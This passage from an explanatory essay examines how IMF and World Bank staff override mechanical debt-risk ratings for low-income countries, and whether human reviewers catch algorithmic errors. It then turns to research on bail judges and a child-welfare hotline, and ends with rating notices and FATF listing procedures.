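| Total public debt (present value), % of GDP | 35 | 55 | 70 |

Present value is the sum of all future payments, discounted at 5% a year, so a long-term loan at low interest counts for less than its face value. Debt service is what the government has to pay on its debt in a given year. The four external indicators produce the main rating, for the risk of external debt distress. Total public debt affects only a supplementary rating of the country's debt as a whole.

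Staff then project each indicator ten years ahead. The baseline is the path they expect, given the government's plans. In the stress tests, they rerun the projection with a shock added, such as a slump in exports or a fall in the currency. Every country goes through the standard tests, and those exposed to natural disasters, commodity prices or bond markets get extra ones. Staff also check the baseline with four "realism tools", including a comparison of the government's planned budget cuts with those that other low-income countries have achieved.

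The mechanical rating then follows from a short rule:

- low risk, if no indicator passes its threshold in the baseline or the stress tests;
- moderate risk, if one does so only in the stress tests;
- high risk, if one does so in the baseline.

A fourth rating, "in debt distress", is for countries already having trouble paying their debts. A breach counts only if it occurs more than once in the ten years, according to the IMF and World Bank's *Review of the Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026), which contains the staff's reform proposals. Breaching the threshold for one external indicator in two of those years is therefore enough for a high-risk rating, however small the breaches.

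### What staff change, and why

A hypothetical country in the medium class shows how an override works. Its government collects $4 billion a year in revenue, and its threshold for external debt service is 18% of that, or $720 million.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt service, % of revenue | 15.8 | 17.1 | 19.0 | 18.6 | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| Excess over threshold, $ million | 0 | 0 | 40 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

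From year 7 the ratio stays low, and the other external indicators never exceed their thresholds in the baseline. The mechanical rating is still high risk because the breach lasts two years. Staff can decide that the breach, which totals $64 million and disappears by itself, is too short and too small to matter, and set the final rating at moderate risk. They could not set it at low risk, because even a mild shock would push the ratio above its threshold.

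Under the two-year rule, moving debt payments earlier can lower a country's risk rating. If the government brought $24 million of payments forward from year 4 to year 3, the ratio would reach 19.6% in year 3 and exactly 18% in year 4. The breach would last only one year, so the mechanical rating would fall to moderate without an override, even though the country would owe the same money sooner. Such cases are a good argument for letting someone review the ratings the rule produces.

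The class matters even more in this example. If the country were in the weak class, its threshold would be 14%, and in most of the six years it would exceed that by far too much for the breach to be called marginal. In the strong class, with a threshold of 23%, it would have no baseline breach. The staff's review found, however, that changes of class have not had much effect on final ratings.

In December 2020, staff gave Benin a better rating than the model had, because the breach was small and lasted only two years, and because they took the government's budget path into account. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group examined the most recent analyses for 66 countries in *The World Bank’s Role in and Use of the Low-Income Country Debt*. Staff had used judgment to change the mechanical rating for 14 of them (21%), making eight ratings worse and six better.

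Timor-Leste's rating improved in June 2021 because its Petroleum Fund holds assets that are easy to sell and large compared with the country's debts. The debt indicators leave out government savings. In Nepal, staff gave weight to remittances, which bring in more foreign currency than exports do. In Bhutan, most of the debt came from Indian loans for hydropower, which staff considered more like foreign investment.

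In March 2021, by contrast, staff rated Samoa's risk higher than the model did. They extended the projection from 10 years to 20 because frequent natural disasters and climate change would probably cause a large and lasting breach in the second decade. This changed the period assessed as well as the rating, since the model normally leaves out those later years.

The guidelines allow staff to downgrade a country for a breach in years 11 to 20 only in exceptional circumstances, when the breach is likely, large and persistent. Yet five of the eight downgrades (Afghanistan, Haiti, Micronesia, Samoa and Tuvalu) relied on breaches in those years. The evaluators concluded that staff had followed the guidelines. That may be right in each case, but the exception was the most common reason for a downgrade. A count of overrides also leaves out the cases where staff considered an override and decided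 against it, which a government would need to see to know whether staff treated it like its neighbours.

### Why a better rating can cost a country money

The rating helps determine whether a country gets grants or loans from IDA, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Under the terms that IMF and World Bank staff described in June 2026, countries that borrow only from IDA, and not from the Bank's main lending arm, are eligible for grants if they are at high risk of external debt distress. This is sensible, because a loan would add to the debt of a government that may already be unable to repay what it owes. But it also means that a country can get better terms with a worse rating, and can lose its grants after what staff call an upgrade.

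Suppose IDA had set aside $100 million for the invented country, which borrowed only from IDA. Under the mechanical rating, the country could receive the money as a grant. Under the override, it would have to borrow the money, and the extra debt would make a future breach slightly more likely. A seemingly favorable decision about $64 million of debt service could therefore leave the country worse off.

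Timing can also matter because IDA usually relies on the latest analysis approved by the end of June. A country whose rating improves in July may therefore keep its grants for another year.

The African Development Bank has also linked its lending policies to the ratings, and a *Joint civil society policy brief* (2025) from debt justice groups points out that they affect how private creditors see a country's risk. Staff at the IMF and the World Bank worry about lenders who apply the ratings mechanically, because many of these lenders can't replace a loan with a grant as IDA does. A government that relies mainly on grants may prefer to be rated at high risk, while one that hopes to sell bonds will want a low-risk rating, and some governments will have both incentives.

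Bias is hard to detect from the direction of the overrides, because staff who wanted to flatter a government would improve its rating, while staff who wanted to be generous to it would lower the rating. The eight downgrades and six upgrades don't suggest routine flattery, but they don't rule out generosity. The IMF and the World Bank are also creditors of the countries they rate. According to Henning, the Bank wants its lending terms to reflect the rating, while the IMF needs to be sure that its programme for the country has enough finance. Both staffs have to agree on the analysis, which gives each some protection against the other's interests.

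### How often high-risk ratings come true

Since staff began using the current version in 2018, every country that newly entered debt distress already had a high-risk rating. But staff rate over a third of the countries as high risk in a given year, and distress followed only about 5% of those ratings within two years.

When debt crises are rare, even a decent test will produce mostly false alarms, so a high share of them is less damning than it sounds. If 35 of 100 country ratings are high risk and distress follows 5% of those 35, there are fewer than two crises and about 33 false alarms. Henning cites work by Von Luckner and three other economists at the World Bank, who tried a very large number of models for low-income countries. Even the best missed about a third of the crises and gave a false alarm in about a third of the cases without distress, which is close to the false-alarm rate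 in the example above.

The two-year test is also a harsh way to judge a rating that covers the next ten years. Some countries are rated high risk only because of debt payments due much later, so it is too early to tell whether staff were wrong about them.

The staff's main reply is that an early warning is meant to prevent the crisis. A government that is warned can look for cheaper finance or reform its budget. At the end of 2025, the framework projected problems within five years for 16 high-risk countries, 15 of which were carrying out reforms under an IMF programme.

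This is plausible but hard to test. Some of those countries would have avoided distress anyway, and if every false alarm is treated as a crisis averted, no number of false alarms could count against the ratings. To measure the effect of the warnings, researchers would need similar countries that ignored them, but with 15 out of 16 in a programme, there are almost none to compare.

The record of no missed crises also depends on the staff's own ratings. Their test counts how many "in debt distress" ratings came after a high-risk rating, and staff assign both. A test against an outside measure, such as missed payments, would be more convincing.

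The review found that overrides based on judgment had generally improved results for countries that differ from the typical low-income country, but had added to the false alarms when staff used them to reflect long-term risks. This suggests that an override like Timor-Leste's, which rests on savings that anyone can check, deserves more confidence than one like Samoa's, which rests on a forecast for the 2030s. Samoa's downgrade wasn't necessarily a mistake, though. If it led to grants, a false alarm would have done Samoa little harm, and IDA would have borne the cost, since it can't lend the same money again to other poor countries.

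### Ghana and the judgments that are harder to see

Besides the risk rating, staff decide whether a country's debt is sustainable, which roughly means that the government can keep paying without restructuring, through policies that are politically and economically feasible. If they find that it isn't, creditors may have to accept losses, which can run to billions of dollars, before the IMF will lend. The current framework has no mechanical rating for sustainability, so staff judge it by looking at how large the breaches of the debt thresholds are and how long they last.

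In 2021, IMF and World Bank staff rated Ghana at high risk but found its debt sustainable, provided that the government carried out its plan to cut the deficit, which their forecasts already assumed it would. Within a year, Henning writes, the Ghanaian authorities had conceded that they needed a comprehensive restructuring. Kenya was also rated at high risk in 2021, and staff found its debt sustainable based on promised reforms. In 2024, a popular uprising against the tax measures disrupted Kenya's programme.

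Staff did not override the risk rating for Ghana, although the case is often used as an example of misused judgment. They had no mechanical sustainability rating to depart from, and so no departure to explain. They warned that weak implementation or worse global conditions could overturn their finding. They also had a reason to hesitate, since finding that a country's debt is unsustainable can scare off lenders and thereby make it unsustainable. Even so, some economists argue that the outcome was foreseeable in 2021. A finding that depends on a government keeping its promises should include an honest estimate of whether it will.

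Henning complains more broadly that the use of judgment is "often opaque". This seems to apply much more to the forecasts than to the 14 recorded overrides, each of which came with a reason that an outsider can dispute. Staff who expect strong growth can keep a country below its thresholds without overriding anything, much as World Bank officials once moved China's rank by changing the data. A 2024 study that Henning cites found that forecasts for low-income countries underestimated public debt after five years by more than 10% of GDP on average. In their own review, staff judged short- and medium-term forecasts fairly accurate, though the pandemic complicates the comparison, and found longer-term forecasts somewhat optimistic about exports and revenue.

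Henning accepts that judgment is unavoidable and wants better procedures for it. Staff should separate their economic analysis from their view of the country's politics and write down the basis for each in terms that later events could prove wrong. They should consult outside experts on the country and check whether those experts agree. For the largest loans, one team should argue the optimistic case and another the pessimistic case before judges from management. The executive boards, which represent member governments, could still decide to lend for strategic reasons, but they should not press staff to change the numbers first.

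These ideas are mostly good. Separating economics from politics would have helped most in Ghana, because readers could have seen how much of the finding rested on one budget plan. But it would be awkward in practice, because IMF staff avoid public comment on a member's politics, and few finance ministers would welcome a published estimate that parliament will reject their taxes. Henning replies that staff can analyse politics without taking sides, and already do so privately. The debate between teams would cause less diplomatic friction, but all the participants would still work for the lender.

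### What changes in 2027

The IMF's board considered a reform of the framework on 9 September 2026, and the World Bank approved it on 15 September, according to allAfrica's *Will Debt Reforms Unlock Africa's Job Potential?* (2026). The institutions announced the decision on 21 September. They expect to start using the new version in the second half of 2027, according to Reuters's *IMF, World Bank move to strengthen debt rules for low-income nations* (2026). Until then, staff will keep using the 2017 version. The review did not fully redesign the framework, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank, IMF Back Changes to Debt Framework for Poor Countries* (2026), and staff judgment remains part of the system.

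The biggest change to the use of judgment in the staff's June 2026 proposals is a mechanical signal for unsustainable debt. For countries at high risk or in distress, a model would estimate the probability that debt is unsustainable and compare it with a cut-off. Staff would set the cut-off to give fewer false alarms than the risk ratings do, because a false alarm could frighten lenders. Staff would still make the final decision, but in a case like Ghana's, readers would know what the model had found, and staff would have to explain any disagreement with it.

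The proposals would build the reasons for some past overrides into the model. Staff had downgraded Togo because of its high domestic debt, which the external indicators don't capture. The proposals would add a full model for overall public debt, with its own thresholds, and separate checks on domestic borrowing. They would also drop the ratio of external debt to exports, which is a poor measure for a country like Nepal, but would still measure debt service against exports.

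Staff would still use judgment to assess long-term risks. A new module would let them model the effects of climate change or public investment on debt, but it would produce no mechanical signal. In *IMF与世界银行重修DSF*, a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Huang and Wu (2026) explain that under the present indicators, a loan for a railway and a loan for wages both appear first as more debt. A government that expects its railway to pay for itself could use the new module to show the calculation, but staff would still have to accept it.

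Staff also proposed to show whether a high-risk rating comes from breaches in the next two years, the following three or later, and how large those breaches are. That could stop a lender from treating a distant problem as an emergency. A new flag would indicate how far to trust the country's debt data. Staff would still have to note their use of judgment in the summary of each analysis and justify it in the text.

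Adding tools may also give staff more excuses for overrides, because when one module looks bad and another looks good, they can cite whichever supports the rating they prefer. Before the reform, *What Policy-Makers Should Watch for in the Review of the Low-Income Country* (2026), from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, argued for clearer and more transparent diagnostics instead of one increasingly complex framework. Von Luckner and colleagues had found that a model with only three variables predicted debt distress about as well as the existing framework. Much now depends on a new guidance note, which is supposed to explain how staff should use the extra signals.

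### What the rated government can do

A government influences its rating mainly through the inputs. It supplies the debt data, and its budget plans shape the baseline, so a credible plan can improve the rating before staff use any judgment. After a war or a natural disaster, a request for World Bank finance can also require a new analysis, which gives the government another opportunity to make its case, though to the same institutions.

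The procedure for settling disputes covers only those between IMF and World Bank staff, for example over growth forecasts. The Independent Evaluation Group's account of the process describes no equivalent for the country's government. The government can complain to the IMF of unequal treatment, but that is not an appeal against the rating. The analyses also go to the executive boards, where every member country has a representative, usually shared with others. Henning reports that IMF directors occasionally challenge the staff's analysis and that the World Bank's board almost never does.

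Governments had more say over the rules. In a public consultation from 5 June to 3 July 2026, the IMF (2026) asked, among other things, whether the new measures of debt-carrying capacity would distinguish better between countries. African finance ministers also discussed the review with the IMF's managing director. Their joint statement, reported by the Nigerian newspaper Leadership, listed transparency, comparability and accuracy as aims. Being consulted on the rules is useful, but it doesn't help a country whose forecast is wrong this year.

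A government can publish its own debt analysis, as Zambia did in July 2023 while restructuring its debt. Doing so may strengthen its bargaining position with creditors and give it better arguments with IMF staff, but Henning considers such alternatives peripheral to the decisions that matter. The legal scholars Bradlow, Lastra and Park go further and propose a mechanism to investigate complaints from anyone who claims that a mistake in a debt analysis has harmed them. In a case like that of the invented country, the first complaint might well be that staff had made the rating too favorable.

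## Whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

An override improves a decision only if the official can tell a wrong score from a right one. IMF and World Bank staff changed 21% of the debt-risk ratings in one set of analyses and gave reasons for the changes, but a good reason doesn't prove that the new rating was more accurate. Researchers have measured reviewers' accuracy mainly in courts, welfare offices and hiring, where people make many similar decisions. Most reviewers in these studies did badly, and those who did well usually had information that the model lacked.

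### When overrides reduce errors

In an invented example, a model produces 60 scores, 12 of which are wrong. Reviewer A reverses 8 of the 12 wrong scores but also 6 of the 48 right ones. Four errors remain and A has added six, so the number of errors falls from 12 to 10. Reviewer B reverses 5 wrong scores and 9 right ones, which raises the number of errors to 16.

| | Wrong scores reversed (of 12) | Right scores reversed (of 48) | Errors afterwards |
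|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Reviewer A | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Reviewer B | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| 14 reversals at random, on average | 2.8 | 11.2 | 20.4 |

Reviewers A and B each made 14 overrides, so their override rates are identical. B does clearly better than chance, but right scores outnumber wrong ones by four to one. To correct more errors than they introduce, a reviewer therefore has to be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong score as a right one. A is about 5.3 times as likely, and B only 2.2 times.

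Reviewers have a harder time reducing errors as the model improves. If only 3 of the 60 scores were wrong, A, at the same success rate, would correct 2 of them but also reverse about 7 right ones, leaving 8 errors instead of 3. An institution that replaces a crude model with a good one may therefore need to change how it reviews the results.

The errors also differ in cost. Overrides are worthwhile if:

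wrong scores reversed × cost of leaving a wrong score > right scores reversed × cost of reversing a right score

Suppose all 60 scores recommend refusing emergency money, and a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a needless payment. B then prevents 15 units of harm and causes 9, so B's overrides reduce total harm even though they add errors. If all the scores recommended paying, even A would prevent only 8 units of harm and cause 18. An institution might therefore reasonably let one official approve a payment against the score but require two to block one.

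### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can make people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or act on a false alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a model after seeing it fail, even if it is more accurate than the people using it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

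*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others stressed officials' discretion or required "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green concluded that the vast majority of research contradicted the policies' shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, because people tended to discount good advice and rely on bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be credible three times as often as they were correct. American judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants, and typically made the results worse. Green argued that the policies gave governments a false sense of security and shifted the blame for bad systems onto junior staff.

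People may also follow advice selectively. The public administration scholars Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But whichever the source, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. They did not find this effect in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, but a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits may have made those participants more cautious.

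Selective adherence is a danger in decisions about countries. A reviewer who already thinks a government is corrupt may accept its bad score without checking, but look hard for mistakes in an ally's bad score.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 people in Germany and Italy who worked in banking or human resources. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. Some decided alone, some had advice from a machine-learning model that used gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of model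 they had and warned that the one using gender and nationality could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and discriminatory models equally. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. The discriminatory model turned this into a bias against women and also pushed choices against Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Even when the model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, however, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The finding suggests that sceptical reviewers may not be enough. Participants rejected much of the advice, but it still changed who got the jobs and loans because it influenced every decision slightly in the same direction.

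### Hotline staff and bail judges

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a model's errors comes from a technical fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States. Staff there decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016 a statistical model gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, but the fault fed it some wrong data, often zeros where there should have been a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the model's launch.

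Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the calls that the model flagged as most dangerous. They investigated 66% of these calls, but only 57% of those flagged wrongly because of the fault. They did better when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with an underestimated risk and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in this band led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had noticed a real risk.

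The result is encouraging but limited. Staff still investigated most of the families the fault had wrongly flagged, and below the highest scores they showed no clear ability to spot an overestimate. This kind of error was also unusually easy to catch, because staff could hear the call and look up the correct records, and they had learned the job before the score existed. A newcomer who sees only the score and the data behind it might not have noticed anything wrong.

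The evidence from bail is much less favorable to human reviewers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommends release or detention based on the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. It is hard to tell whether the judge or the algorithm is right, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. But judges received cases more or less at random, so the paper uses differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. It then compares each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate.

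When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked the overrides at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar years of experience, although fewer of the good judges had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, none of which the algorithm considered, while the bad judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The bad judges also overreacted to recent cases. After hearing one in which a different defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, they detained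 more low-risk defendants.

Public pressure does not seem to help reviewers catch errors. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that just before a competitive election, judges facing the vote were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation have less to fear if the decision turns out badly. The same is presumably true of an official who signs off a country's rating.

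### Experiments with language models

The studies above used older kinds of model, but since 2025 researchers have also tested how people respond to advice that imitates a large language model. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified men of different races. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was severely biased, they chose the favoured candidates about 90% of the time. Wilson and colleagues found that, in some circumstances, the recommendations can sway even people who think they are poor quality.

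That rate is far higher than the 55% in the European experiment. One likely reason is that the American candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little else on which to base a choice. If so, a reviewer who gets a score and a file with little other information will follow the score.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested which errors people notice by asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted the kinds of mistakes language models make. Participants corrected 82% of the misspelled numbers and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category. But when they had to apply a rule about which emissions counted, they caught only 31% of the errors.

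Country scores depend on many definitions, such as whether a state-owned company's loan counts as public debt. A reviewer may notice a mistyped export figure because it looks odd, but can miss an error in applying a definition even after studying the number at length.

A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better because they missed fewer errors, although they also changed more figures that were correct. It didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This is a little surprising, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which early experience of a system strongly shaped later behaviour.

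Language models can also make mistakes when an institution uses them as reviewers instead of humans. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by language models that were checking work on compliance tasks. Detailed records of how the work had been done led some of the models to confidently reject correct work, although the records did not make the models miss more errors. Such a reviewer could look strict while adding errors, as reviewer B does.

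### Whether agencies should first prove that oversight works

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. If the evidence is missing, the agency should not use the algorithm in its decisions. Walter (2023) similarly argues, in a policy brief on the European Union's AI law, that people should monitor AI only where they have proved effective in the case at hand.

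Reviewers do sometimes catch errors, as the Allegheny staff did. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that designers should let people contradict the machine, because any system can develop a fault. If Allegheny had barred staff from doing so until it had proof, nobody would have corrected the faulty scores. The top 10% of bail judges are another reason not to abolish overrides based on average results.

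I think Green is right about the burden of proof, but an institution can't always meet it in advance.

A fault like Allegheny's appears only once the system is running. Having no score may also be worse, since officials would then rely on their own judgment, which invites political pressure. A workable version would require agencies to test the score on past cases before launch and publish results afterwards, using the score only as advice in the meantime. The Allegheny study supports this version as much as it supports the reply to Green, because it is the sort of evidence about a single office that Green wants agencies to produce.

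### How to organise and test the review

The reviewer needs information that does not come from the model. For a drought payout, that might be reports from farmers' groups or a field visit. An explanation of the model's score is a poor substitute. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, and that they help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard bad recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

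Reviewers also need time, but time alone may not help much. In the emissions experiment, time spent was almost unrelated to accuracy in the raw figures. After adjusting for other factors, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants caught more errors but also made more needless corrections. Extra days are most useful if the reviewer spends them gathering new facts.

Departing from the score should be no riskier for an official's career than following it. This is hard to achieve because the safeguards against political overrides, such as written reasons and a named decision-maker, also make honest overrides more troublesome. When Beck and colleagues required participants to supply the right figure for each one they marked wrong, participants made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also wrongly changed fewer correct figures, so accuracy didn't fall. An institution could reduce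 the imbalance by asking for a short written reason whether the official follows the score or not.

It also helps to have reviewers record a judgment before they see the score, which reduces over-reliance according to the research in *Trusting the Tool*. This works only if someone other than the reviewer runs the model. A country economist, for example, could write down an expected risk class and the two or three facts behind it, and then open the model's result. The economist can still change the class, but the file shows what changed and why. Years later, the institution can compare the economist's first judgment, the mechanical rating and the final rating with what happened.

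To test whether reviewers catch errors, an institution can plant some in old files. It should do this as an exercise, so that no real government receives a false rating. Most of the planted errors should involve rules and definitions, because typing mistakes are too easy to spot. The files must also include plenty of correct scores, and the institution should count needless changes as well as missed errors.

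A test with a larger share of wrong scores than real work can make a reviewer look more useful than they are. If half the scores in a test of 96 files were wrong, reviewer B would typically catch 20 of the 48 errors and spoil 9 correct scores, reducing the errors from 48 to 37. B would appear to pass, but in real work, where only one score in five is wrong, B adds more errors than B removes. The institution should therefore use the test to measure how often a reviewer catches errors and how often they spoil correct scores, then apply both rates to its best estimate of the model's real error rate.

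Reviewers need to be tested more than once, because people change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. Comparing new users with long-time users shows the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether the former users' skills have declined. Few international bodies have enough staff for such a trial, but any of them could occasionally ask experienced reviewers to rate an old case without the model's score.

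Override rates are easy to track but also easy to misread. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) judges whether oversight is merely nominal by how often reviewers reject recommendations. A rate near zero is a warning, because reviewers may be approving everything or may fear the consequences of disagreeing, but the rate would also be low if the model were nearly always right. A very high rate may mean that the model is out of date, that staff distrust it or that someone is pressing for particular results. A perfect reviewer would override the model exactly as often as it was wrong, so an override rate is hard to interpret without an independent estimate of the model's error rate. Even when the two rates match, that alone does not prove that reviewers are catching the model's errors, as the example of the bail judges shows.

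### What changes when the decision is about a state

None of these studies tested decisions about states, and some of their methods would not work there. The biggest difficulty is the small number of cases. IMF and World Bank staff changed 14 ratings in the set of 66 countries. Suppose 8 of those changes could be shown to be right and 6 wrong, as with reviewer A. A reviewer whose overrides were right only half the time, and so did no good on balance, would still get at least 8 of 14 right in about 40% of such samples. A good chance of telling the two reviewers apart would require roughly 300 overrides, or more than 20 rounds of ratings at 14 a round, and the model would have changed several times by then.

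The outcomes are also harder to observe. A court soon learns whether a released defendant has missed a hearing, but a debt rating covers the next ten years, and the grant that follows from it may prevent the predicted crisis. And institutions don't assign countries to officials at random, so a team with a poor record may just have had the hardest countries.

Bail judges are supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a decision about a state may have several legitimate aims. An override that serves one of those aims does not necessarily mean that the reviewer predicted badly.

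In some ways, reviewers of country scores should do better than judges. They may have weeks for each case, often work in teams and can ask the finance ministry about a strange figure, which is the kind of independent information that helped in Allegheny. But the ministry has an interest in the answer, and a government has far more ways to put pressure on an institution than a defendant has on a court. A simple error count would also be a poor measure of success, because one missed error about a large country can affect more people than ten about small ones.

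A method from university admissions may suit these decisions better, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment at a selective college that varied which of two equally defensible scores reviewers saw for an application. An international body could do the same with old country files and two reasonable versions of its model. If the final ratings depended heavily on which version reviewers had seen, the body would know that they were adding little judgment of their own.

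## Notice, reasons and a chance to reply before the decision takes effect

Reviewers catch more of a model's errors when they have facts the model lacks, and the affected government often has those facts. Its officials may know that a revenue figure is two years old, or that parliament has repealed a law that counted against the country. But they can point this out only if they know which figures and laws went into the decision. Without that information, a government can appeal its score as unfair but can't show where the mistake is.

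Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, make a similar argument about public authorities in the European Union (EU) that use AI. In their view, any kind of human review requires detailed reasons, especially about the information and data used. They also note that when software has done most of the work, the official who signs the decision often can't search all the databases again by hand. Such an official can't write honest reasons afterwards either, so the system, whether it is AI or a spreadsheet, has to record its inputs when it calculates the score.

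### What a usable notice contains

Suppose the invented country from the debt-rating example receives a letter with only its final rating, moderate risk. Its finance ministry would have nothing to check. A usable notice would look more like this:

| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | Debt service of $760 million in year 3 and $744 million in year 4, from the ministry's records; revenue of $4 billion a year, from the staff's forecast |
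| Model version | 2017 framework, medium class |
| Threshold | 18% of revenue, in more than one year |
| Mechanical rating and override | High risk; staff changed it to moderate because the breach is small and short |
| What would change the mechanical rating | Revenue of about $4.13 billion in year 4 |
| Effective date | 1 July, when new lending terms begin |
| How to reply | In writing by 31 May, with supporting data, to a named official |

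If revenue in year 4 were $4.13 billion, debt service would be 18% of revenue instead of 18.6%. The breach would then last only one year and would not count. So the mechanical rating depends on about 3% of one year's revenue forecast, and the ministry can check whether the staff left out a tax instead of disputing the whole analysis. Or it may challenge the override, because a high-risk rating could bring grants instead of loans. It could do neither if the notice left out the threshold and the override.

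Staff can find which changes would reverse a decision by altering one input at a time and recalculating. This is easy with a short formula, but a machine-learning model may have hundreds of inputs, and many combinations of small changes could reverse its result. In that case, the notice should focus on changes that the government could make or prove, rather than on things it cannot change, such as last year's rainfall.

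The model version matters because a new version can change a country's rating even if the country's circumstances are the same. That could happen to some countries in 2027, when the new debt framework replaces the 2017 one.

### How a country gets onto the FATF's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) keeps two public lists of countries that fall short of its standards on money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", is for countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 in June. The black list has three countries: Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF calls for countermeasures against the first two but only for extra checks on dealings with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries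 From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

Experts grade each country, a fixed rule counts the grades, and governments then decide by consensus. The procedure uses no statistical model.

The grades come from a mutual evaluation, in which assessors from other countries examine the laws and visit the country. They rate its laws against 40 recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also rate how well the system works in practice on 11 outcomes, as high, substantial, moderate or low. The FATF's member governments, meeting in plenary, then adopt the evaluation. Under the procedures in FATF (2024), a country goes to the International Co-operation Review Group for observation if it meets any one of four tests:

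| Test | Threshold | An invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant | 15 or more | 14 |
| The same ratings among six core recommendations | 3 or more | 2 |
| Outcomes rated low or moderate | 9 or more, at least 2 of them low | 9, of which 1 low |
| Outcomes rated low | 6 or more | 1 |

The core recommendations include making money laundering a crime, identifying customers and reporting suspicious transactions. The FATF last amended these procedures (FATF, 2022) in June 2026, so a government facing evaluation should check the numbers against the latest text.

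The invented country narrowly avoids referral. If the assessors had rated one more recommendation partially instead of largely compliant, it would have 15 poor ratings and the plenary would refer it. One more low rating among the nine weak outcomes would also lead to referral. Its government can therefore see which ratings are worth disputing before the plenary adopts them, while a country with 25 poor ratings would gain little from disputing one.

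Any delegation to the FATF or one of its regional partner bodies can also nominate a country for review on the basis of "direct and specific knowledge", for instance because it consistently fails to cooperate with foreign investigators. A country is also reviewed if it refuses to take part in the system or to let its evaluation be published promptly.

The review group then decides which countries to review actively. It gives priority to FATF members, countries that the World Bank classes as high-income (unless they have two or fewer banks) and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits). The rest go into a pool, and the group can select them for review at any time.

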